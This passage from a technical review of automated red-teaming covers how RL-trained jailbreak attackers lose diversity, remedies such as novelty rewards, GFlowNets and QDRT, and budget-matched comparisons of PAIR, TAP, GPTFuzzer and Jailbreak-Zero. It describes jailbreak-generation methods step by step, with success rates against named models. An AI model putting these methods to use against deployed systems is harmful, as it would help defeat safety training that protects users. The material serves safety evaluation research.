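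The attackers mostly presented their requests as fiction, and their word choice became steadily less random during training. The researchers reported diversity scores only for attackers trained against a fixed target, GPT-4.1, and gave none for an untrained attacker. The results therefore show that the attackers ended up using a narrow range of attacks, but not how much variety they had lost.

Tava measured that loss in a November 2026 reproduction, using attack diversity retention, the share of the untrained attacker's spread that remains after training. He trained Qwen2.5 14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender, updating the defender once after every two attacker updates. He rewarded the attacker only for success. The table shows results on 26 goals that he kept out of training, with success measured against the original defender.

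| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 8 attacker updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 16 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals achieved on the first attempt, after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three attackers lost well over a third of their spread while becoming far more successful, but the loss wasn't steady. Retention rose to 1.41 after the first update in one run and to 1.66 after the second update in another, so a developer who checked only early in training would have concluded that training was increasing diversity.

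The attackers' favoured strategy changed too, so they didn't simply do more of what had worked at the start. In the first three updates, 53% of successful attacks asked for the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, and 14% used hypothetical framing. In the last three, 16% asked for another format and 63% used hypothetical framing.

Tava stopped training after seeing that all three runs had fallen below his threshold of 0.75, which makes his confidence intervals somewhat optimistic. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final retention figures to between 0.68 and 0.72, which is a smaller but still clear loss.

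### Six possible causes

In a second study, Tava looked for where in the training loop the narrowing begins. In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, the defender replies, the judge marks successes, and the attacker's weights change once. He considered six possible causes.

| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | What the runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | The defender learns to refuse most attacks, so only a few kinds still work | Attacks narrowed sooner when the defender never changed |
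| Success edge | Some attacks work better than others even against a fixed defender | Attacks similar to earlier successes did better in every run |
| Reward reinforcement | Each update makes successful attacks more common in the next batch | Successful attacks were less varied than the whole batch |
| Limit on training attacks | Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which could be a skewed sample | The sample was as varied as the whole batch |
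| Very large updates | A few big changes push the attacker into a narrow region | Attacks also narrowed in a run with only small updates |
| Measurement | Retention falls because attacks get longer | Correcting for length removed only part of the fall |

The study had three arms, all starting from the same untrained models. The first used ordinary co-training, the second kept the defender frozen, and the third halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The success rates below are the share of attacks that succeeded, again measured against the original defender.

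| | Co-trained defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention at iteration 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Retention at iteration 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed even when the defender was frozen, and did so about six iterations sooner, so the narrowing does not depend on the defender adapting. One plausible reason for the earlier narrowing is that a successful attack keeps working against a frozen defender, while an adapting defender forces the attacker to try others for a time. By iteration 24 the two arms differed by only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Defender updates therefore seem to delay narrowing without preventing it. Each update was only about 12 optimisation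 steps, so a defender that learned faster might have a different effect.

The lower learning rate looks best in the table partly because that attacker had learned less. Tava also compared the arms at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 with the co-trained defender, 0.75 at half the learning rate and 0.68 with the frozen defender. Slower training delayed both the loss of diversity and the attacker's success.

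### Why the successes matter

For each goal, Tava divided the average distance between successful attacks by the average distance between all valid attacks. A random subset of the valid attacks would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio was between 0.70 and 0.93 throughout the new runs. It was also below 1 at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first update of each, before training had changed the attacker.

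Training makes the attacker's next batch more like its successes. Because those successes are less varied than the rest of its attacks, each update reduces the variety of the attacks, and the successes in the new batch are closer together again. With a ratio of 0.85, an attacker that copied its successes exactly would keep only 52% of its spread after four iterations. The co-trained attacker took 24 iterations to fall that far, so each update must have moved it only a small part of the way toward copying them exactly.

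Tava also checked whether attacks similar to earlier successes are more likely to succeed. For each new attack, he found the most similar attack on the same goal in the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, new attacks whose nearest neighbour had succeeded were about 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than the rest, in all three arms. Similar attacks therefore tend to have similar chances of success, so training can improve the attacker by favouring attacks like those that worked before. The advantage was about the same just after a defender update as when the defender hadn't changed, so the updates did little to make past successes less predictive.

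Late in training, most attacks in every arm shared the same four-word opening. Over the last six iterations of the co-trained arm, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%. This closely resembles the calculation with A and B. The attacker had almost stopped using the other attacks, even though they still often worked. Tava's penalty weight was only 0.005, far too low to preserve much variety against a 10-point difference in success rate.

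Tava concludes that the success edge probably determines which kind of attack the attacker settles on, and that reward reinforcement probably makes it settle. The second part is less certain because he didn't measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. In the three earlier runs, strategies that were overrepresented among successes showed little or no tendency to gain share in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. The correlations were higher in the new arms, at 0.30 to 0.65. The attacker may also have become better at attacks with the common opening by practising them more, in which case the 10-point difference would be partly a result of the narrowing.

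Each arm ran only once, so small differences between them are hard to interpret. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their retention already differed by 0.16. The early narrowing with a frozen defender is more convincing, because its retention at iteration 12 was three standard deviations below the average of four runs with an updated defender. A single judge determined which attacks succeeded, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand, so the success edge could reflect biases in the judge instead of weaknesses in the defender. All the distances come from one embedding model.

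### Premature convergence in genetic search

Genetic search can narrow in a similar way. The descendants of a few good candidates can take over the population before the search has found better ones, a problem called premature convergence. Early versions of ToxSearch converged on a single topic, and even in searches that divided the population into species, the best prompts grew more alike.

Both processes multiply the share of whatever succeeds. Suppose a genetic search picks parents in proportion to fitness, with no mutation or crossover, and that A and B have fitness 0.6 and 0.5. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. If A starts at 10% of a large population, it reaches about half after 12 generations and 99.9% after 50. Nothing in this process limits A's share, whereas a drift penalty sets a share at which A should stop growing.

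*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) makes the link to evolution more exact by showing that models trained with reinforcement learning follow the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. For a trait of the text itself, the change equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. If 20% of attacks share an opening and an update multiplies their total probability by 1.5, the covariance is 1.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the share rises to 30%.

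Under the equation, a trait can spread without causing success if it accompanies something that does. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The shared opening in Tava's runs may have spread in the same way. Offspring in a genetic search can also inherit features of a successful parent that didn't contribute to its success.

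The main difference is that training narrows the model that writes the prompts, while a genetic search only loses prompts from its population. The search can recover by drawing fresh prompts from its unchanged rewriting model or restoring old ones from an archive. After training, fresh samples from the attacker are narrow too. Old attacks can go back into the training data, but recovering the attacker's original range may mean returning to earlier weights.

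A trained attacker also tends to use similar attacks on different goals, whereas a genetic search that runs separately for each goal may converge on a different attack each time. In Tava's co-trained arm, the average distance between attacks on different goals fell by 41%, and the evaluation goals had not been used in training. The attacker had learned a general way of writing attacks, which makes it useful on new goals but also limits the variety of its attacks on them.

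When a genetic search converges prematurely, it gets stuck below the fitness it could have reached. A trained attacker can narrow its range of attacks while its success rate keeps rising, as happened in all three of Tava's first runs. A developer who tracks only success would notice that a genetic search had stalled, but could easily miss that an attacker had stopped trying other attacks.

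## Which changes to training keep an attacker diverse?

A stronger drift penalty is the simplest way to keep a trained attacker diverse, but it also holds the attacker close to a starting model that may attack badly. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several penalty weights, and none gave both varied prompts and a high share of toxic replies. Sampling from the attacker at a higher temperature added some variety, but less than their proposed method.

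| Remedy | What it changes | How it should keep attacks varied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for novelty | Objective | Repeating an old attack earns less |
| Sampling in proportion to reward | Objective | Weaker attacks keep a share of the output |
| Retraining on stored successes | Data | Early finds count as much as recent ones |
| Making the target safer | Target | Old attacks stop working |
| Asking for named kinds of attack | Objective and data | Each kind has its own reward and its own store |

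Most of the experiments used small open models as targets, so they are better evidence of how the remedies compare than of how often attacks would succeed against current commercial models.

### Rewarding new attacks

Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven red teaming adds three terms to the usual reward. Two penalise similarity to everything the attacker has written so far in training, one measuring it with Self-BLEU and the other with embeddings. The third, an entropy bonus, rewards randomness.

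Take the attacker from the previous section, whose attacks of kind A succeed 60% of the time and those of kind B 50%. Suppose it has mostly written A, so a new A has an average similarity of 0.8 to its earlier prompts and a new B only 0.3. A third kind, C, is strange text that never succeeds and has a similarity of 0.1. Subtracting the similarity, multiplied by a weight, from the success rate gives these rewards:

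| Weight | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.01 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.05 | B |
| 3 | −1.80 | −0.40 | −0.30 | C |

With a low weight the attacker stays with A, and with a high one it does best by writing useless text. Hong and colleagues list the need to tune these weights as a limitation.

In their own tests, rewarding novelty did not make the attacker less successful. The attacker, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, drew about as many toxic replies as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when it extended film reviews, and more when it wrote instructions for two chatbots. Its prompts were also more varied by Self-BLEU and embedding distance. The reward includes both measures, but adding only the Self-BLEU term also raised embedding diversity, so the gain didn't depend entirely on optimising both.

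The attacker also found 196 prompts that drew replies the toxicity classifier labeled toxic from Llama 2 7B, a model trained to avoid such replies. The four examples in the paper's main text are innocent questions with confused answers, one of which denies that college football is a real activity. The attacker may therefore have achieved some of its novelty by finding new mistakes in the classifier.

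Other researchers got worse results from the same idea. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a novelty-seeking attacker against Gemma 2B, and none of its attacks succeeded. Kwon and colleagues found that adding novelty cut the share of successful attacks from 92% to 37% and raised the number of distinct successful attacks only from three to four.

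The method may also be unreliable from run to run. When Yun and colleagues tested it on Gemma 3 4B, the average success rate over three runs was 67%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Those figures are consistent with two runs in which nearly every attack worked and one in which nearly none did. The prompts were fairly far apart in embedding space but covered few categories of harm, so in this test the gain in diversity did not extend to a measure outside the reward.

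### A similarity penalty that sometimes broke training

Padmakumar and colleagues tried a related penalty on their general-purpose attacker. Before training, they had the model write attacks for all the training prompts. During training, they penalised each new attack for its average similarity to that fixed set, giving the penalty the same weight as success.

Because the set is fixed, this incentive differs from curiosity. It pushes the attacker away from what it wrote before training but adds no penalty for repeating the same unusual attack.

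The penalty had mixed results. In one setting, with Qwen3 8B as both target and judge, it slightly lowered success on familiar goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones. The successful attacks were also more varied than those of the untrained model. In the setting that had worked best without the penalty, training with it collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

The researchers couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to try other weights. One possible reason is that the reward for success was too small. Their appendix lists it as 0.2 for these runs, although they report elsewhere that 1 worked best. If 0.2 is not a misprint, an unfamiliar attack that failed could easily have received a higher reward than a familiar one that worked.

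They measured diversity by embedding similarity, the same quantity the penalty acts on. They reported no separate measure of wording or strategy, and when they read the attacks they couldn't identify anything new that the penalty had added.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace the aim of earning the highest average reward. The attacker should instead write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with half the reward of another should appear half as often. Lee and colleagues applied this to red teaming with a reward of the form:

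**R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ)**

Here s(x) is the judge's score for prompt x, averaged over several responses, and π₀(x) is the probability of x under the starting model. Including π₀(x) keeps the text natural. The positive numbers β and γ set how strongly each part counts.

Suppose only three prompts exist, all equally natural. The table shows how often an ideal attacker would write each one.

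| Prompt | Judge's score | Share if β = 1 | Share if β = 0.5 | Share if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 50% | 62% | 95% |
| B | 0.6 | 37.5% | 35% | 5% |
| C | 0.2 | 12.5% | 4% | under 0.001% |

An attacker that only maximised its average score would write A every time, and a GFlowNet with a small β comes close to doing the same. The GFlowNet that Yun and colleagues describe has exactly the same ideal distribution as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, so any extra variety must come from how the attacker is trained towards that distribution.

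For each prompt, training reduces this loss:

**(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²**

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, which is 1.6 in the example with β = 1. Suppose the attacker writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The bracketed expression is then 0.47 for A, −1.32 for B and −0.22 for C. Training therefore lowers A's probability and raises the other two, although A succeeds most often. The loss also works for prompts from earlier in training, so the program can store old attacks in a replay buffer and train on kinds that the attacker has nearly stopped writing.

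With GFlowNet training alone, only 11.6% of attacks against Gemma 2B succeeded, and Lee and colleagues found it hard to choose a β that gave both success and variety. They therefore added a second stage, which changes the training data. It collects every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness, then trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them all equally. This raised the success rate against Gemma 2B to 85.2%. With Llama 2 7B as the target, the second stage took two hours, after almost 42 for the first. Jailbreak-Zero changes the data differently, by removing near-duplicates from its training examples.

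Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5% against the same target, about 13 percentage points higher than the more diverse attacker, but the prompts it generated were almost identical to one another. Lee and colleagues measured diversity by average embedding distance. The loss doesn't include this measure, but the measure isn't fully independent of training, because the replay buffer rejects prompts too similar to those already stored.

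The gain in diversity did not extend well to categories of harm. Yun and colleagues trained the same two-stage attacker and found that its prompts were fairly far apart in embedding space but concentrated in a few categories. All the examples they published from one target concern finding out where somebody lives.

### Removing an unstable estimate

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so a GFlowNet program has to learn an estimate of Z along with the attacker. If that estimate is wrong, the corrections to the attacker are wrong too. Suppose the attacker in the example already has the ideal shares, but the estimate of Z is twice its true value. Every prompt then has an error of log 2, or 0.69, which training would reduce by making every prompt less likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all fall, and each update only lowers those of the prompts that happen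 to be in the current batch.

Stable-GFlowNet, the method of Kwon and colleagues, compares two prompts at a time instead:

**(log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))²**

Z cancels out when two prompts are compared. With shares of 80% for A and 10% for B, the expression is log 8 − log(0.8/0.6), or 1.79, and it reaches zero only when the ratio of A's share to B's is 0.8/0.6. The method also skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise in the target's responses or the judge's scores.

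A third change is to require a minimum level of naturalness instead of multiplying the reward by π₀(x), which strongly favours short, predictable text. In an example from Lee and colleagues, two grammatical prompts drew harmful replies about as reliably as a shorter one, but their total rewards were more than 10²⁴ times smaller. Stable-GFlowNet averages the log-probabilities of only the seven least likely tokens in a prompt. If that average is too low, the prompt gets no reward, and otherwise it keeps its full score.

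The researchers tested these changes separately. The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024, counting attacks with similar embeddings as one.

| Naturalness rule | Learned estimate of Z | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the starting model's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Minimum log-probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

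Without any rule, the attackers wrote gibberish that the judge scored as mildly harmful. Changing the rule helped more than removing the estimate of Z, even though the paper is mainly about that estimate's instability. Skipping near-equal pairs raised the best result to 121 distinct attacks. The pairwise form wasn't essential, since replacing the estimate with a batch average gave 106 distinct attacks and replacing it with a batch median gave 110.

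In the main comparison, over three runs against Qwen2.5 1.5B, the full method found 134 distinct attacks and an ordinary GFlowNet found 18. The full method's success rate was slightly lower, at 92.6% against 93.8%. Its attacks were also more diverse on measures that training did not use, with a Self-BLEU of 0.64 rather than 0.98 and seven harm categories rather than four. However, its roughly 950 successes contained only 134 distinct attacks, so most were repeats. The paper's comparison with Rainbow Teaming is hard to use, because one table lists a 66% success rate for that method and another lists only 38 successes in 1,024 attempts.

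### Making the target safer during training

Active Attacks leaves the GFlowNet objective alone and changes the target, which becomes a defender:

1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps and store every prompt that the judge scores highly enough.
2. Fine-tune the defender to refuse all the stored prompts.
3. Return the attacker to its starting weights and empty its replay buffer, but keep the main store of prompts.
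4. Repeat until training reaches 5,000 steps, then train a final attacker to imitate the stored prompts from every round.

If the in-car assistant were the defender and the first attacker found that hurried requests made it suggest badly rated restaurants, fine-tuning the assistant would remove the reward for those requests. The next attacker would have to find another weakness. Defender training added only 6% to the running time.

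Yun and colleagues report that their method found attacks in 6 of 11 hazard categories, while ordinary reinforcement learning, the novelty reward and the GFlowNet each converged on one. The published evidence for these counts is six examples per method, which don't show how evenly the attacks were spread across categories. One of the six categories is doubtful because its example is an ordinary medical question about treating tetanus, which the judge counted as harmful specialised advice.

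The main diversity measure in Active Attacks is categorical distance, the share of pairs of prompts that fall into different categories. Active Attacks scored better on it than the baselines, but the measure counts harmless prompts as a separate category. Failures can therefore raise the score: an attacker that failed half the time and otherwise produced one kind of harm would score about 0.5.

The method did fail more often. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against each original model, before any safety fine-tuning.

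| Target | GFlowNet | GFlowNet with Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.7% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.3% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.6% | 98.0% |

The objective doesn't include a diversity measure, so in that sense any such measure is a fair test. However, the categories come from the same classifier that supplied the rewards. In a run with a different classifier as judge, average embedding distance was 0.53 (standard deviation 0.06) with Active Attacks and 0.47 (standard deviation 0.03) without, a modest improvement given the standard deviations.

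These results can be consistent with Tava's finding that updating the defender delays narrowing without preventing it, because Tava kept training one attacker, while Active Attacks restarts its attacker each round and pools the results. Each attacker may still become narrow, but the pool stays diverse if each settles on something different. Yun and colleagues found that diversity rose from round to round and levelled off after five. They did not test resetting the attacker against an unchanged target, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from restarting.

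### Asking for named kinds of attack

At each step, QDRT gives the attacker a risk category and an attack style to target, taken from a 154-cell grid. The reward is the product of the probability that the response falls into that category, the probability that the prompt has that style, and the harmfulness score.

Suppose the program specifies a role-play attack on privacy. An attack with a category probability of 0.8, a style probability of 0.9 and a harmfulness score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.50, the product of the three. A more harmful attack in the wrong style, with values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.95, gets only 0.08.

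Wang and colleagues train four attackers at once and divide the attack styles among them. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns each attacker the styles it already uses most. The replay buffer is a MAP-Elites grid that holds several prompts per cell, so a successful style can't displace the others.

The table gives each method's QD-score (maximum 154) and coverage. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method, and Ruby Teaming is a version of Rainbow Teaming with a memory of earlier successes.

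| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5, 58% | 74.8, 82% | 64.6, 54% |
| REINFORCE | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNet | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
| QDRT | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

The paper's headline gains for QDRT, 26% in QD-score and 28% in coverage, are averages over the three targets and are measured only against the GFlowNet. The gains in QD-score and coverage were 27% and 30% on Llama, 22% and 31% on Gemma, and 29% and 23% on Qwen. These are relative gains, so the 30% coverage gain on Llama is a rise from 74% to 96% of cells.

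Nearly all the improvement in QD-score came from filling more cells. Dividing each score by the number of filled cells gives an average of 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. On average, the best attack in a filled cell was therefore about as harmful with either method. The paper doesn't give the share of all attacks that succeeded, so it's unclear whether that share fell.

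Much of the coverage came from naming the category and style in the attacker's instructions, even without reinforcement learning. An attacker trained only to imitate example prompts covered 60%, 69% and 73% of the cells on the three targets. Adding the two labels to its instructions raised this to 75%, 83% and 82%, slightly more than the fully trained GFlowNet.

QDRT optimises the same grid that measures its success. When a different language model relabelled the styles, QDRT's lead over the GFlowNet in QD-score was 34% on Llama, 25% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen, so the lead doesn't depend on one model's labels. But the relabelling kept the same list of styles. Wang and colleagues don't report Self-BLEU or embedding distance for the trained attackers, which would show whether the attacks within those styles also differ in wording and meaning.

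Using several attackers also helped. In tests on three smaller targets, four attackers with the ordinary GFlowNet objective beat a single one, even without the grid or the named styles. With the full method on Gemma 2 9B, going from four attackers to eight raised the QD-score from 93.9 to 99.6, while coverage stayed at 98%.

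## Which methods succeed most often on an equal budget?

In the best-matched comparison, Hu and colleagues gave three methods the same number of tokens. Simply writing many prompts independently and keeping the best worked better than refining prompts step by step. The test covered only attacker-model methods, and most other published success rates can't be ranked against each other.

### When two success rates are comparable

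A fair comparison needs the same goals, the same judge and the same rule for counting attempts. The counting rule alone can change a result greatly. Suppose each of a method's prompts has a 5% chance of success. With one try per goal, the method succeeds on 5% of goals. With 30 independent tries per goal, if one success is enough, it succeeds on 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited paper had compared two methods on unequal budgets. The paper reported that its own method, which samples responses under many settings, succeeded on 89% of goals. It reported 31% for GCG, which uses the target's gradients to write a string of tokens that it adds to the request. The first method could pick the best of 392 responses to each goal, while GCG got one. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98% of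 the time.

One research team recommends a baseline that uses no attack method. The team sent 160 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. Some of the 83% may be false successes, because every extra try gives the judge another chance to label a harmless response as harmful.

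Using the same judge for every method helps only if the judge makes mistakes about equally often on each method's responses. The clearest example is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested PAIR and TAP on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It used a fast scorer during the attacks and a panel of five language models afterwards, and counted a success only if at least four of the five agreed. The panel confirmed 54% of TAP's apparent successes but only 16% of PAIR's.

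| | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved according to the fast scorer | 49% | 16% |
| Goals achieved according to the panel | 7.7% | 8.5% |

PAIR and TAP were about equally successful according to the panel, although the fast scorer's figures, which follow from the confirmation rates, would make PAIR look three times as successful. PAIR's result may be too low, because it stopped working on a goal as soon as the fast scorer reported a success, and most of those successes were false. The goals also differed somewhat, since PAIR attacked only 4,346 of TAP's 7,826 goals.

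### How many goals and how many runs?

With 200 goals, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Detecting rare failures takes much larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if none of 520 independent prompts draws a harmful response, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a clean pass below 5%.

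Detecting a change in a low rate is harder still. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. With HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, the chance is 19%.

These figures assume independent trials, but the trials in an adaptive attack aren't independent. In a PAIR loop, each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones, so Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial. Prompts built from the same template also provide less information than unrelated ones. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

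A method with a high success rate can still be a poor test of safety. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure on a new model reduces the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign broke 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure would reduce those odds only to two thirds of what they were.

Chance also affects which attacks a search or training run finds, so Tava reports every run separately and adds interval estimates.

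In software testing, Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand have asked researchers to repeat runs of randomised tools and report effect sizes. A few runs are rarely enough. If two equally good methods are run three times each, all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time by luck. With five runs each, that falls to 0.8%. EvoTox's 100 runs per setting meet this standard, but most of the comparisons below give only a single figure for each method.

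### Genetic methods head to head

HarmBench made controlled comparisons much easier in 2024 by testing 18 attack methods on 33 models with standard goals and a common judge. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers point out that HarmBench didn't systematically report the resources each method used.

One small study reports both success and cost for three methods run against Llama 3.1 8B. It used 18 HarmBench goals, with 500 iterations per goal and Llama Guard 3 as the final judge. PAPILLON is a fuzzer like GPTFuzzer, but it starts without human-written templates. AttnGCG is a version of GCG that also tries to draw the target model's attention to the added tokens.

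| | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON | AttnGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 15 of 18 (83%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |
| Queries to the target | 9,000 | 6,600 | – |
| Tokens used by helper models | 988,160 | 3,788,181 | – |
| Cost of helper models | $0.47 | $2.70 | – |
| Running time | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min | 6 h 26 min |

GPTFuzzer was more efficient because it tried each new template on all 18 goals, while PAPILLON wrote new prompts for one goal at a time. GPTFuzzer achieved 11 more goals than PAPILLON, and the 95% intervals for their success rates, roughly 59% to 96% and 6% to 48%, don't overlap. This gap is too large for a single goal to reverse, although Martignago and colleagues warn that one goal could change the ranking.

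The counting rule is a bigger problem because it gave the methods unequal numbers of chances to pass the final judge, Llama Guard, even though they ran for the same number of iterations. For GPTFuzzer, the researchers checked the responses that its own judge had accepted until Llama Guard also accepted one. For PAPILLON, they counted only the best-scoring attempt on each goal, and for AttnGCG, only the response to its final string.

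GPTFuzzer also started with 25 human-written templates. The study doesn't report how often they worked unchanged, so it isn't clear how much of the 83% came from the search.

Sun and Karafili compared their genetic algorithm and mutation-only search with AutoDAN. They turned off language-model rewriting in all the methods, which removed one of AutoDAN's strengths. The table shows the share of goals for which the target's reply contained no refusal phrase.

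| Method | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 23.5% | 100% |
| Mutation-only search | 30.3% | 100% |
| AutoDAN, basic version | 37.9% | 98.7% |
| AutoDAN with the word-level stage | 61.3% | 99.0% |

Vicuna was too easy to attack to show which method was better. AutoDAN did better on Llama 2, probably because it has access to the target's token probabilities, while Sun and Karafili's methods use only the replies. Sun and Karafili's mutation-only search beat their genetic algorithm, but it also had a larger population (14 prompts instead of 10), so the result doesn't show that crossover is useless.

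Sun and Karafili's comparison with AutoDAN may not have used the same goals for every method. They say they used AdvBench's harmful instructions because AutoDAN needs them, but the success rates and running times they give for their own methods are identical to those from an earlier experiment on AdvBench's harmful strings. They also don't state AutoDAN's query budget. Their measure of success is lenient, since 65% of the strings counted as successes without any attack when they removed Llama 2's system prompt.

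### Sampling many prompts and keeping the best

Software testers often check whether a guided search does better than random testing. Hu and colleagues' Jailbreak-Zero is the closest counterpart to random testing among these methods, although it adds a selection step at the end:

1. An attacker model reads the goal, without any list of attack strategies, and writes 1,000 prompts independently.
2. Two small open models answer each prompt five times. A judge counts the harmful answers, which gives the prompt a score from 0 to 10.
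3. The 30 prompts with the highest scores go to the real target, once each.
4. The goal counts as achieved if any of the 30 replies is harmful.

No prompt builds on an earlier one, so the search can't get stuck on a plateau or in a local optimum.

On 200 HarmBench goals, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This scoring is generous because a goal counts as a success if the judge flags any of 30 replies. If all goals were equally hard and the tries independent, a 16% chance of success per prompt would be enough to reach 99.5%, and 10% would be enough for 96%. Two people who checked flagged replies agreed with the judge on 82% of them and confirmed at least one harmful reply for every goal they checked.

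Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with equal budgets. They first matched the number of calls to the attacker model, then the number of tokens, counting each output token as three input tokens. All three methods used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later method that builds a library of attack strategies as it works.

| Method | GPT-4o, equal calls | GPT-4o, equal tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal calls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal tokens |
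|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero | 98.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 86.5% | 37.5% | 37.0% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 39.0% | 28.0% | 22.0% |

The choice of attacker model mattered much more than the attacker's instructions. Jailbreak-Zero did just as well on Claude with PAIR's instructions, but its success rate fell from 96% to 30.5% with Vicuna 13B as the attacker. The gap on Claude is also too large to be due to the choice of goals. Older methods may therefore look weak in the literature partly because researchers first tested them with weaker attackers.

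The budgets may still favour Jailbreak-Zero. Matching calls to the attacker leaves out the small models' answers (10,000 per goal in the main experiment) and the judge's evaluations of them. The paper doesn't say whether the token budget includes these. But Jailbreak-Zero sends only 30 prompts per goal to the real target, which is a large advantage if the target is expensive or limits queries.

Other results support this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that having an attacker make independent first attempts worked better than letting it refine its attempts. In Franco's tests on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, more than half of TAP's successes came at the first of three steps.

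Refinement can help only if a failed attempt shows what to change. If every prompt gets the same refusal, a fresh prompt is about as likely to succeed as a revised one.

Sampling doesn't always beat search. Hu and colleagues didn't test genetic or quality-diversity methods on an equal budget, and STELLAR's genetic search clearly beat random sampling from the same features. STELLAR's targets failed often and its judge gave graded scores, so the search had much more information to work with.

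### What training gains in success and loses in variety

The same study measured the trade-off between success and variety, using its 14 categories of harm instead of specific goals. A prompt counted as a success only if Llama 3.1 8B gave an unsafe response in all five tries.

Hu and colleagues then trained the attacker to prefer successful prompts to failed ones, using 2,000 pairs for each of the nine categories that the untrained attacker had covered. They trained one version on randomly selected successes. For the others, they started with a larger pool and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar prompts until 2,000 were left.

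| Attacker | Successful prompts | Topics per category | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.1% | 196 | 9 |
| Trained on random successes | 56.2% | 182 | 13 |
| Trained on 2,000 chosen from 3,000 | 54.9% | 216 | 13 |
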